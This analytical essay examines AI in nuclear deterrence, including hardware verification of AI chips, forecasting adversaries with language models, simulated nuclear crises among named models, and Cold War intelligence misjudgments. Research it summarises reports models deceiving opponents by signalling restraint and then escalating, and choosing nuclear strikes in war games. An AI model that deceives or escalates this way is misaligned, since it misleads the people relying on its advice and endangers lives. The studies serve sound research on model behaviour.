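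Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, so that states could show what they are developing without intrusive inspections. She thinks a fast, visible race to AGI would be safer than a slow, secret one. Her argument assumes moderate transparency from the start, and she concedes that a state that opens up while its rival hides its work could end up at a disadvantage. Brundage objects to the speed because competitors in a hurry neglect safety.

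The most ambitious technical proposal is to build verification into the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an extra processor that could prove what the chip had been used for, or block forbidden uses. An international body would register chip factories, data centres and relevant chips, supervise production, and take apart perhaps one in a thousand finished devices to check for tampering.

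Such sampling has a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single altered chip. Its chance of catching at least one of n altered chips is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 1,000 chips and 95 percent for 3,000. Sampling could therefore expose a large secret training project, which needs thousands of chips. It would seldom stop someone who needed only one altered chip to copy a finished model out of the protected system, so Aarne and Petrie combine it with other safeguards and the work of national intelligence agencies.

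States would worry most about secret weaknesses in an inspection chip's design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a Chinese official might expect the same of an American-designed chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, that must agree before the device works. This might raise the cost of the protection from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. Governments would still be reluctant to allow any foreign component inside the machines that run their economies.

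Even a perfect system of this kind would mainly reveal large training runs in data centres. It would not detect a drone that finds its target with a $100 computer, or the order on when a battery commander should trust the software.

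## Using AI to predict an adversary

Analysts have to infer whether a rival's leader means to attack, because even an inspector with full access to the rival's computers would not know. They use speeches, troop movements and spies' reports, and can now give the same material to a language model.

The simplest use is to have a model read speeches, newspapers and intercepted messages. It can go through more in a day than a team could in a year, and flag a change of wording that people would miss. It can also test rival explanations. If a neighbour calls up reservists, the model could list what analysts should see next if the call-up is an exercise, a bluff or the start of a war, then compare each list with incoming reports. The most ambitious use is simulation, in which a model plays the foreign leader and planners test threats on it.

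Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict adversaries' behavior in nuclear crises. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he imagines that the United States has destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model of China's leaders, aims and forces might give a 68 percent chance of conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input among several. Peters invented the numbers, and real ones would be very hard to check. To be 95 percent confident that the risk to Hawaii was no higher than 2 percent, analysts would need about 150 similar attacks, none of which led to a nuclear strike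 on Hawaii.

### Seeing through a bluff

Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute worries that Chinese or North Korean planners who believe AI gives them perfect insight into American thinking may discount both what Washington says and how it moves its forces. Chinese officers might also think they had used AI to find a "peaceful" way to gain more control over Taiwan, although no American president has to behave as their model predicts.

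Cronin acknowledges that AI could instead give leaders a more accurate sense of the danger of war and so reinforce deterrence. His evidence that rivals already rely on AI predictions is thin, because neither of his examples shows a leader using AI to predict an American decision. He cites a 2023 paper by Chinese military researchers about experiments with commercial language models, and research suggesting that North Korea has used machine learning to wargame artillery fire.

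The mechanism is still plausible, and it does not require a very bad model. In the running example, an attack is worth 52 to the adversary before any punishment, waiting is worth 10, and punishment would subtract 100. Suppose the adversary's leader thinks there is a 50% chance that the defender's threat is real. Attacking then has an expected value of 2, which is less than the value of waiting, so he waits. Now suppose an AI system classifies the threat as a bluff.

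| How often the system is right | Chance that the threat is real, given this report | Value of attacking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 45 percent | 7 | Wait |
| 58 percent | 42 percent | 10 | Either |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 32 | Attack |

A leader who believes the system is right 80 percent of the time will attack if it reports a bluff. If it is really right only 55 percent of the time, he faces a 45 percent chance of punishment, not the 20 percent he expects. But if a system that is right 80 percent of the time reports that the threat is genuine, the attack is worth −28. Good prediction therefore strengthens sincere threats and weakens bluffs, but a leader who trusts a poor system can fail to be deterred by either. Leaders will struggle to learn how good their system is, because a government that is bluffing tries to look exactly like one that is not.

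### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London ran the most detailed experiment on how language models interpret each other's behavior in a nuclear crisis. (He is not Keith Payne, who features in the debate over tailored deterrence.) He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios covered crises such as a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and fear of a first strike. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine had only a general limit of 40.

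On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, which was its declared intention, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 described options. Payne had assigned each option a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, with 100 for all-out conventional war and 450 for a nuclear strike on a military target. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed the action higher up the scale, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

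In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or above. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two options in that range, 850 and 950, are threats against cities rather than strikes, so the share of games with actual use may be lower. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2 into the other two. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence.

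| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses against other models, no deadline | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses against other models, deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Actions that matched its signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Actions more aggressive than its signal | 18% | 24% | 10% |
| Actions less aggressive than its signal | 11% | 26% | 15% |
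| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Usual direction of error | Almost none | Expected too much aggression | Expected too little |

The scores overstate how accurate the forecasts were, because the easiest predictions earn the most credit. Twelve options, from sending all forces home to all-out conventional war, have values between 0 and 100, so a forecast of 50 would count as close whichever of them the opponent chose. For actions valued from 250 to 850, the nearest other option was at least 75 points away, so only an exact forecast counted as close.

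Claude deceived its opponents selectively. Its actions below 200 matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500, it went further than it had signaled 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as building trust at low stakes and exploiting it at high ones. Its opponents could see the record but did not adapt.

GPT-5.2's opponents made a mistake similar to the one Cronin fears. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and kept losing. In one game with a deadline, it signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but took only conventional action. Gemini took this mismatch as evidence of a bluff and forecast a conventional offensive. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into strategic nuclear war. Gemini had read the record correctly, but the record came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to wait.

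Threats usually failed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could track what happened next, and after 27 percent of 285 explicit conditional threats. The game's rules may partly explain this, so the results don't establish that AI ignores deterrence. The side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. According to Payne's appendix, each side saw the other's signal only after both had moved, so a threat could not prevent the action taken on the same turn. In the first-strike scenario, the models were also told that failing to act first meant certain destruction.

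The models' choices in these games had no real consequences. Human players with the same instructions might have escalated too, but Payne did not test any. He concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines varied along with the scenarios, which makes the effect of time pressure hard to isolate.

### Human experts and newer models

Concern about escalation by language models predates Payne's work. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of invented countries for 14 simulated days and gave them 27 possible actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over a whole simulation, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. Companies have replaced those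 models several times since, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

Few studies compare language models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) ran a fictional US-China crisis with 214 national security experts, then had language models simulate teams of players. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the human ones, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. Payne adds that the models did not represent meaningful differences between opponents. If this is still true of current models, it would be a serious weakness in a tool for tailoring deterrence.

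The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), has no human baseline. It gave eight newer models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and wording, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of these answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

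The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the model might reverse its recommendation if asked again. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

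Small changes to the instructions can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt never mentioned casualties or morality. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, the model launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an order to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while adding an order to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37 percent. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

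GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes the effect of experimental design easy to see.

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games |
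| Touchent | Advise on the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

Payne's figures count any action at 450 or above, and a long game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question. Even so, a range from under 2 percent to 100 percent suggests that no single rate describes how likely the model is to use nuclear weapons.

### Playing a leader and predicting one

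An AI model playing a foreign president produces one plausible course of action for the character described in its instructions. The simulation can be convincing and still be a poor forecast, because a forecast must estimate how likely each course of action is for the real president, who may be ill, badly informed or lying to colleagues.

Jensen and colleagues' results show why it is difficult to predict an adversary with AI. The models they tested chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This might reflect real knowledge of the two countries' policies or the way English-language writers describe North Korea. The study does not show which. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Public doctrine is useful evidence, but planners most need to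 know whether a leader would break such a promise in a war he was losing.

Running a simulation many times does not solve this problem. If a simulated leader attacks in 600 of 1,000 runs, the planner has a good estimate of how often that model attacks under those instructions. But all the runs share the same assumptions, so the real leader's chance of attacking could still be 5 percent. A precise percentage is hard to forget, and Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, fear that planners will carry such numbers into their judgement of real threats, a process they call "synthetic foresight". They cite no case of this happening.

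Payne's experiment tested prediction, but only of other language models. Governments could test how well a system predicts people by recording its forecasts of routine decisions, such as whether a rival will recall an ambassador or extend a military exercise, and scoring them afterwards. A system that failed at this would deserve little trust in a crisis. Success would be encouraging but not decisive, because a rival's behaviour in ordinary times may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a crisis, just as GPT-5.2's quiet early turns were a poor guide to its last ones.

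### The Soviet RYAN programme

In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to foresee an American nuclear attack through a programme called RYAN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The programme included a computer model that scored the balance of power and a worldwide search by intelligence officers for signs of war.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a formerly secret American review, describes a Soviet model that scored the country's power against American power, which was fixed at 100. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, fed the model about 40,000 weighted items of economic, political and military data, reportedly chosen because the Soviets thought such factors had decided the Second World War. The model's designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at a score of 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the score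 had fallen to 45.

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. They therefore used the computer to measure Soviet weakness, and they treated that weakness as a forecast of American aggression. Even a perfectly accurate score would have given them no evidence of what President Ronald Reagan intended.

The KGB's leadership also concluded that an attack was coming before its stations abroad were told to look for signs of one. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, says the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, told his officers in May 1981 that Washington was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In November, KGB stations abroad received their first instructions to look for preparations. Fischer thinks memories of Germany's surprise invasion in 1941 influenced the search.

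Some of the people involved saw the danger of collecting too many signs. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), by East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, records a KGB general's advice not to be deceived by the large number of Western measures that matched the indicators. The general wanted the list limited to steps that an attacker would have to take. Yet the note also calls for analysts to read captured Western documents "from the RYAN perspective", and it shows that the two services were still developing computer systems to evaluate the reports.

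A hypothetical version of such a system shows how selective reporting can produce a confident wrong answer. Suppose each sign on a list appears in 90 percent of the months before an attack and in 30 percent of ordinary months, and the chance of an attack is 1 percent before anyone looks for signs. In an ordinary month, officers would see about six signs from a list of 20. If they also reported that the other 14 were absent, the computer would put the chance of attack close to zero. But officers ordered to find preparations tend to report only the signs they see, so the computer could wrongly rate an attack as likely.

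| Signs on the list | Sightings in an ordinary month | Chance of attack, counting sightings and absences | Chance of attack, counting sightings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | Under one in a million | 21% |
| 20 | 6 | Under one in a million | 88% |
| 30 | 9 | Under one in a million | 99.5% |

A longer list of warning signs increases confidence in the wrong answer, because it produces more sightings while absences are never entered into the computer. The calculation also treats each sighting as separate evidence, though one NATO exercise might lead to cancelled leave, full command posts and more radio traffic at once. If a single exercise explained all six sightings on the middle list, they should count roughly as one, and the chance of attack would be about 3 percent instead of 88 percent.

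A modern language model could catch both errors if asked what was missing and which reports had a common cause. It would not do so reliably if it were told to look for preparations and given only the alarming reports, so "from the RYAN perspective" would be a bad prompt, just as it was a bad order to analysts.

It is uncertain how much harm RYAN did. The Advisory Board and Fischer both conclude that Soviet fear of an attack was genuine. In November 1983, during the NATO nuclear exercise Able Archer, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Colom Piella (2024) argues in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* that the common view of RYAN as central to that crisis is probably wrong. The Board could not establish how much the computer model influenced Soviet leaders, and found no evidence that they had tied it to war plans. RYAN is therefore better evidence that a warning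 system can reinforce its users' fears than that such a system nearly caused a war.

### AI as a second opinion

American analysts misread the same events without using a computer. In two estimates in 1984, they stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war and treated Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Advisory Board found that they had explained away facts that did not fit their view, and it warned against mirror-imaging. Americans knew they were not going to start a war and too easily assumed that Soviet leaders knew it too.

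The Board wanted analysts to write out each serious explanation in full, then estimate how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. It suggested three for the Soviet alarm: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear of attack. Suppose analysts had judged these 50, 30 and 20 percent likely, and had rated the harm from wrongly rejecting them at 1, 2 and 50. Multiplying each probability by its harm rating gives 0.5, 0.6 and 10, so real fear would have been by far the most important explanation to prepare for, despite being the least likely.

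The best case for using AI to read an adversary's intentions is that it can help argue for views most analysts reject. Making such an argument takes an analyst's time and may lose her some goodwill among colleagues. Software can draft the argument in minutes, search old reports for facts that support it, and list what would prove it wrong. Analysts can check all of this against the evidence, which they cannot do with a bare statement that the chance of attack is 12 percent. Peters argues that if AI predicts an enemy's reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Using AI for a second opinion is easier to justify, because a model that predicts no better than the analysts can still turn up something they missed.

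Because people tend to defer to machines, analysts should write down their own estimate before they see the software's. The software should receive the raw reports without the agency's conclusion. Jensen and colleagues' findings are a reason to ask several models the same question many times, in different wordings and with different countries in the leading role. If the answers vary, analysts should tell officials so rather than report an average. Consistent answers are weaker support than agreement among independent experts, because the models have probably learned from much of the same text.

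During Able Archer, the American officers in charge saw evidence of the unusual Soviet alert and chose not to respond. The Board thought they were right but attributed the decision to instinct, because nobody had told the officers that Soviet thinking might have changed. A two-page paper on the possibility that the Soviets were really afraid would have given them a better reason for holding back.

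## Overestimating, underestimating and misjudging an adversary's AI

In the early 1980s, Soviet analysts overestimated American hostility, while American analysts underestimated Soviet fear. A government can misjudge a rival's AI in similar ways. It can overestimate or underestimate the rival's capabilities, or judge a system's sophistication correctly but misjudge how the rival would use it. Each error leaves the defender badly prepared in a different way.

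### The three errors in the deterrence condition

Suppose the adversary gains 100 (B) from a successful attack, loses 40 (L) from a failed one, loses another 200 (C) if it is punished, and gains nothing (S = 0) by holding back. These numbers are invented and separate from the running example. If p is the chance that the attack succeeds, the attack is worth 140p − 40 on average before any punishment. The adversary therefore holds back if the chance of punishment, r, is greater than 0.7p − 0.2.

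A defender that underestimates the adversary's AI prepares for too small a threat. Suppose it estimates p at 0.5, which makes an attack worth 30 before punishment, and arranges its forces so that r is 0.25. Punishment then subtracts 50, so deterrence seems to hold. But if AI has raised p to 0.8 and the adversary knows it, an attack is worth 72 before punishment and 22 after it, so the adversary attacks. A smaller underestimate would have done no harm, because an r of 0.25 is enough to deter an attack for any p below about 0.64.

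Overestimating an adversary's AI can also cause deterrence to fail. Suppose a defender plans for a p of 0.8 when the true value is 0.5. It tries to raise r above 0.36, although anything above 0.15 would be enough. If it does this by building extra missile shelters, it mostly wastes money. But it may also adopt launch on warning or let junior officers order retaliation. If these steps raise r to 0.37, attacking is worth −44 to the adversary. But if the adversary thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the defender's forces will fire even without an attack, waiting is worth −50, so attacking becomes the better choice.

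The third error is misjudging how the adversary will use its AI. Suppose the adversary has software that recognises vehicles in satellite images. The defender knows how good the software is and assumes the adversary will use it to aim artillery at the front. Instead, the adversary uses it to find the defender's retaliatory missiles. This leaves p at 0.5 but cuts r from 0.2 to 0.05, which raises the value of an attack from −10 to 20. The defender strengthens the front until p falls to 0.4. This lowers the expected gain to 16, but the expected punishment is only 10, so the adversary still attacks. If the defender had hidden its missiles better and restored r to 0.2, it would have deterred the attack without reinforcing the front.

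### The bomber and missile gaps

Cold War misjudgments of an adversary are better documented than those involving AI, because governments have opened the archives and analysts eventually counted the weapons. In the 1950s, American intelligence had little evidence from inside the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders liked to exaggerate.

According to the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear heavy bombers at the start of 1956 and would have some 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The CIA based this forecast largely on what it thought Soviet leaders would want. It reasoned that they would need to attack American nuclear forces and could not yet rely on missiles, so they would build many long-range bombers. The CIA conceded that its evidence was "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary",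 and that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls the forecast mirror-imaging, because analysts expected the Soviet Union to copy the American bomber fleet even though the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing.

Soviet showmanship added to American fear of Soviet bombers. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, describes a flypast in which a small group of bombers passed the crowd, turned round out of sight and passed again. It says the fear of Soviet bombers forced the American government to speed up production of B-52s. In April 1956 a Senate subcommittee opened hearings on whether the US Air Force had the money and policies it needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings* (1957) reproduces the subcommittee's conclusions.

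That July, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. According to *Metz, France*, an online account of the flights, this evidence allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s. But the government had to keep the U-2 secret, so it could not show Congress why the estimates were falling, and the public argument continued.

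The missile gap came next. Until March 1957, American analysts expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 or 1961, which proved about right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The analysts moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and predicted that the Soviet Union would have as many as 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, when it actually had four. Its first ICBM was a technical achievement but a clumsy weapon, and Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better one. A government that sees an impressive new AI model from a rival's laboratory could likewise overestimate how much of that capability the rival's army already has.

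Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of a CIA history, compares many of these forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

| American forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers (made 1955–57) | 700–800 | No more than 150, plus about 50 fitted as tankers |
| Refuelling tankers by 1959 (made 1954) | 850 | About 70 at most |
| ICBMs by mid-1961 (made December 1957) | Up to 500 | 4 |
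| ICBMs by mid-1963 (made August 1960) | Up to 700 | About 209 |
| ICBMs by mid-1965 (US Air Force, June 1961) | Up to 1,150 | 209 |
| Medium bombers by 1958 (made 1954–57) | About 700 | More than 1,400 by 1960 |
| Launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles (made 1960) | 250 | 709 by 1964 |

As the last two rows show, American analysts underestimated the forces that could reach Europe and the American bases there, even though they overestimated those that could reach the United States. Garthoff attributes this mainly to a misunderstanding of Soviet priorities. Americans regarded Europe as a "peripheral" theatre, but it mattered to Soviet planners because NATO's nuclear forces there were close to Soviet territory. This was the third error, since the analysts knew the Soviet Union could build bombers and missiles in large numbers but misjudged what it wanted them for. British analysts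 worked from much the same raw intelligence and did better on ICBMs, though not on shorter-range missiles, because they started from different assumptions.

Assumptions mattered so much because the same evidence could support opposite conclusions. When the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical trouble, while the Air Force thought the missile was ready and already being deployed. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army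 and Navy predicted about 50, which was still more than ten times too high.

Satellites ended the argument over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. To show that the suspected missiles did not exist, analysts still needed photographs of every place where they might be. By September 1961, they had covered enough of the country to cut the estimate sharply. Satellites can't photograph an army's AI models as they can its missiles, so an overestimate of AI could last longer.

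By then the error had changed American forces. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the United States started or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and by 1961 the missile gap was in its favour. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, described the build-up of Minuteman and Polaris missiles as insurance in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). Overestimation was only one cause of the build-up, since the armed services and several politicians wanted these weapons anyway.

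US Air Force analysts had also warned in December 1960 of a critical 24 months in which Soviet leaders might exploit their missile advantage. The Cuban missile crisis came within that period, but Garthoff traces it to Soviet weakness in strategic weapons, which the American build-up had presumably made worse.

### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

The best-documented underestimate came in the following decade and concerned the same weapon. In March 1963, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* said the evidence did not suggest that the Soviet Union was trying even to match the United States in intercontinental weapons. Three years later, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* raised the forecast of Soviet launchers for fiscal year 1968 from the intelligence agencies' 514 to 582 to between 600 and 700. By 1971 the Soviet Union had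 about 1,450, and the United States had 1,054.

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* finds that analysts in the 1960s underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as their predecessors had overestimated it, though the error was a far smaller share of the actual total. They did not see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up.

This underestimate did not cause deterrence to fail. Several hundred more Soviet missiles hardly changed the punishment the Soviet Union could expect, because American submarines would still have survived to retaliate. Deterrence might have failed if analysts had missed a new way of finding those submarines.

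American analysts had more trouble with a Soviet defensive system known as Tallinn. According to the State Department's history of the period, they could not at first tell whether it was meant to shoot down aircraft, missiles or both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, cited Tallinn as a reason to build an American missile defence called Nike-X. As more information arrived, analysts decided that the system was weak and no major threat to American retaliation. The purpose of an adversary's AI could be just as unclear. Software that tracks fast objects on radar, for example, might serve a city's air defences or a national missile shield.

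### Believing in a capability that does not exist

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on three RAND workshops with AI and nuclear specialists in 2017. The participants disagreed about whether AI would let a state find and target a rival's nuclear launchers. Geist and Lohn concluded that such a system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A government that thinks its missiles are exposed will act on that belief, even if the rival's software would miss half of them.

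The consequences depend on which side believes in the system. The table assumes that it does not work well enough for a disarming strike.

| Does the owner think it works? | Does the rival think it works? | Likely danger in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both sides see an advantage in firing first |
| Yes | No | The owner attacks, and the rival's surviving weapons retaliate |
| No | Yes | The rival disperses its missiles, prepares to launch on warning, or gives way |
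| No | No | The system adds no new danger |

In the third case, the owner knows it has no usable weapon, but its rival is frightened. The owner may like this, because a feared counterforce capability can win concessions in a crisis without anyone mentioning it, as Geist and Lohn point out. Bargaining this way would be risky, since a rival that expects to lose its missiles could decide to use them instead of conceding.

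Geist and Lohn also suggest that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works. A system that finds 90 of 100 launchers could lead its owner to attack and still leave ten for retaliation. This is plausible if the leader trusts the software's claimed accuracy, but a more careful leader would ask about the remaining ten launchers.

Geist and Lohn's evidence for these reactions comes from Russia. In November 2015 Russian television showed a plan for the nuclear torpedo then called Status-6 and later Poseidon. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. Russia had also returned to large silo-based missiles with several warheads, with the Sarmat, although it had once planned to give such missiles up. Silos are easy to find, so the Sarmat makes most sense for a country that means to launch during an attack rather than wait it out. Geist and Lohn attribute the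 return to silos to Russian fears for the safety of mobile launchers. But Russia had other worries, including American missile defences, so the two weapons are better evidence that fear of a first strike changes a country's forces than that AI does.

Status-6 in turn alarmed Western observers. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant it as a last resort for retaliation, but many in the West saw it as a doomsday machine.

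Fears about AI now exist on several sides. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who say that China and Russia increasingly worry about American technology for tracking mobile launchers. They also cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argues for mobile land-based missiles because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. So some Chinese experts worry that the United States could track the same kind of launcher that an American expert recommends as safer. Whether either kind of tracking would work is still in dispute, but the Chinese and American governments could spend heavily before that is settled.

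A mistaken belief about a rival's intentions can also become true because a government acts on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country which races to build AGI makes its opponents more likely to race. Suppose each of two countries values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the chance that the other will race is below one in three. If analysts put that chance at 40 percent when it is really 20, their government races, the rival sees this and becomes more likely to race too, and even 40 percent soon looks too low. Supporters of a race assume different values, under which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The overestimate matters only if both countries would prefer mutual restraint.

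### Russian and Western ideas of deterrence

Governments can misjudge how a rival will use AI because the two sides mean different things by deterrence. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026, Cambridge University Press) compares the Western idea with the Russian concept of *sderzhivanie*, which translates more exactly as "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence mostly means threatening to respond if the adversary acts. *Sderzhivanie* also includes acting first to restrain the adversary. It continues in both peace and war, and it combines nuclear and conventional weapons with diplomacy and the manipulation of information.

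Russian military theorists also write about "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent sees and believes so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. This requires understanding in detail how the opponent reasons, and AI might help with that.

Suppose Western analysts learn that Russian commanders have software that combines satellite images, sensor data and news reports and then suggests options. Russian planners have shown interest in such tools. Under the Russian concept, commanders might use the software to choose the moment for a limited early strike meant to frighten NATO into stopping. To deter that, NATO would have to convince Moscow that its forces would keep fighting after such a strike. An analyst who described the software accurately but relied on Western ideas about its use might assume that it was there to confirm an attack and speed up retaliation, and so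 wrongly recommend that NATO avoid anything that looks like a first strike.

Zatsepina gives an example from outside AI. Some Western analysts assume that Russia keeps low-yield nuclear weapons to exploit a gap in the American arsenal, because Washington would have to answer a small strike with a much larger one. The Russia specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, found no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. In their reading, Russian strategists expect American restraint because a regional war in Europe is far away and matters less to the United States. If they are right, new American low-yield weapons would fill a gap that Russian strategists were not counting on.

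Zatsepina expects AI to amplify such misunderstandings, because software built on one country's assumptions would misread the other's signals, and do so quickly. Zatsepina bases this conceptual argument on doctrine, official statements and other scholars' work, and makes no claim about how far Russia has integrated AI into its nuclear decisions. People already misread Russian doctrine without AI, and a model trained on a great deal of Russian military writing might catch a mistake that an American analyst would miss. The effect would depend on whether its users asked it to look for other meanings.

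Knowing that two countries think differently also doesn't show what either wants. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints a critique of American estimates. According to the critique, analysts saw Soviet nuclear forces through the Western concept of deterrence and ignored the Soviet wish to use those forces for political pressure. Garthoff also accuses the estimators of mirror-imaging, but thinks they were right that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to deter.

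### When ambiguity deters

A rival's wrong estimates may not matter much, because uncertainty can itself discourage an attack. Under its 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia aims to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Supporters of this approach would say that a state gains when rivals have to guess what its AI can do.

The effect of uncertainty depends on the adversary's attitude to risk. With the numbers from the start of this section and p at 0.5, suppose the adversary thinks r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3. An attack is then worth either 30 or −30, which averages zero, the same as if the adversary knew that r was 0.15. The uncertainty therefore makes a leader who cares only about the average no easier to deter. A cautious leader will give more weight to the possible loss of 30 and hold back, while a gambler will be drawn to the possible gain. Strategic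 Command raised this difficulty about keeping adversaries guessing. Ambiguity can also deter by making the adversary assume the worst, which raises its average estimate of r.

The effect of ambiguity also depends on what the rival is unsure about. If a rival doesn't know how many armed drones a defender has hidden, it may reasonably fear a long war. If the rival doesn't know whether the defender can find its nuclear missiles, it may fear that waiting will leave it disarmed, and S falls. The case for ambiguity is therefore strong when it concerns how a state would respond to an attack, but weak when it concerns the state's ability to carry out a first strike.

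Exaggerating one's strength can also prompt an adversary to build up its own forces. Khrushchev's boasts may have made the United States more cautious for a few years, though this is hard to establish, but they also helped persuade it to build the missiles that left the Soviet Union behind.

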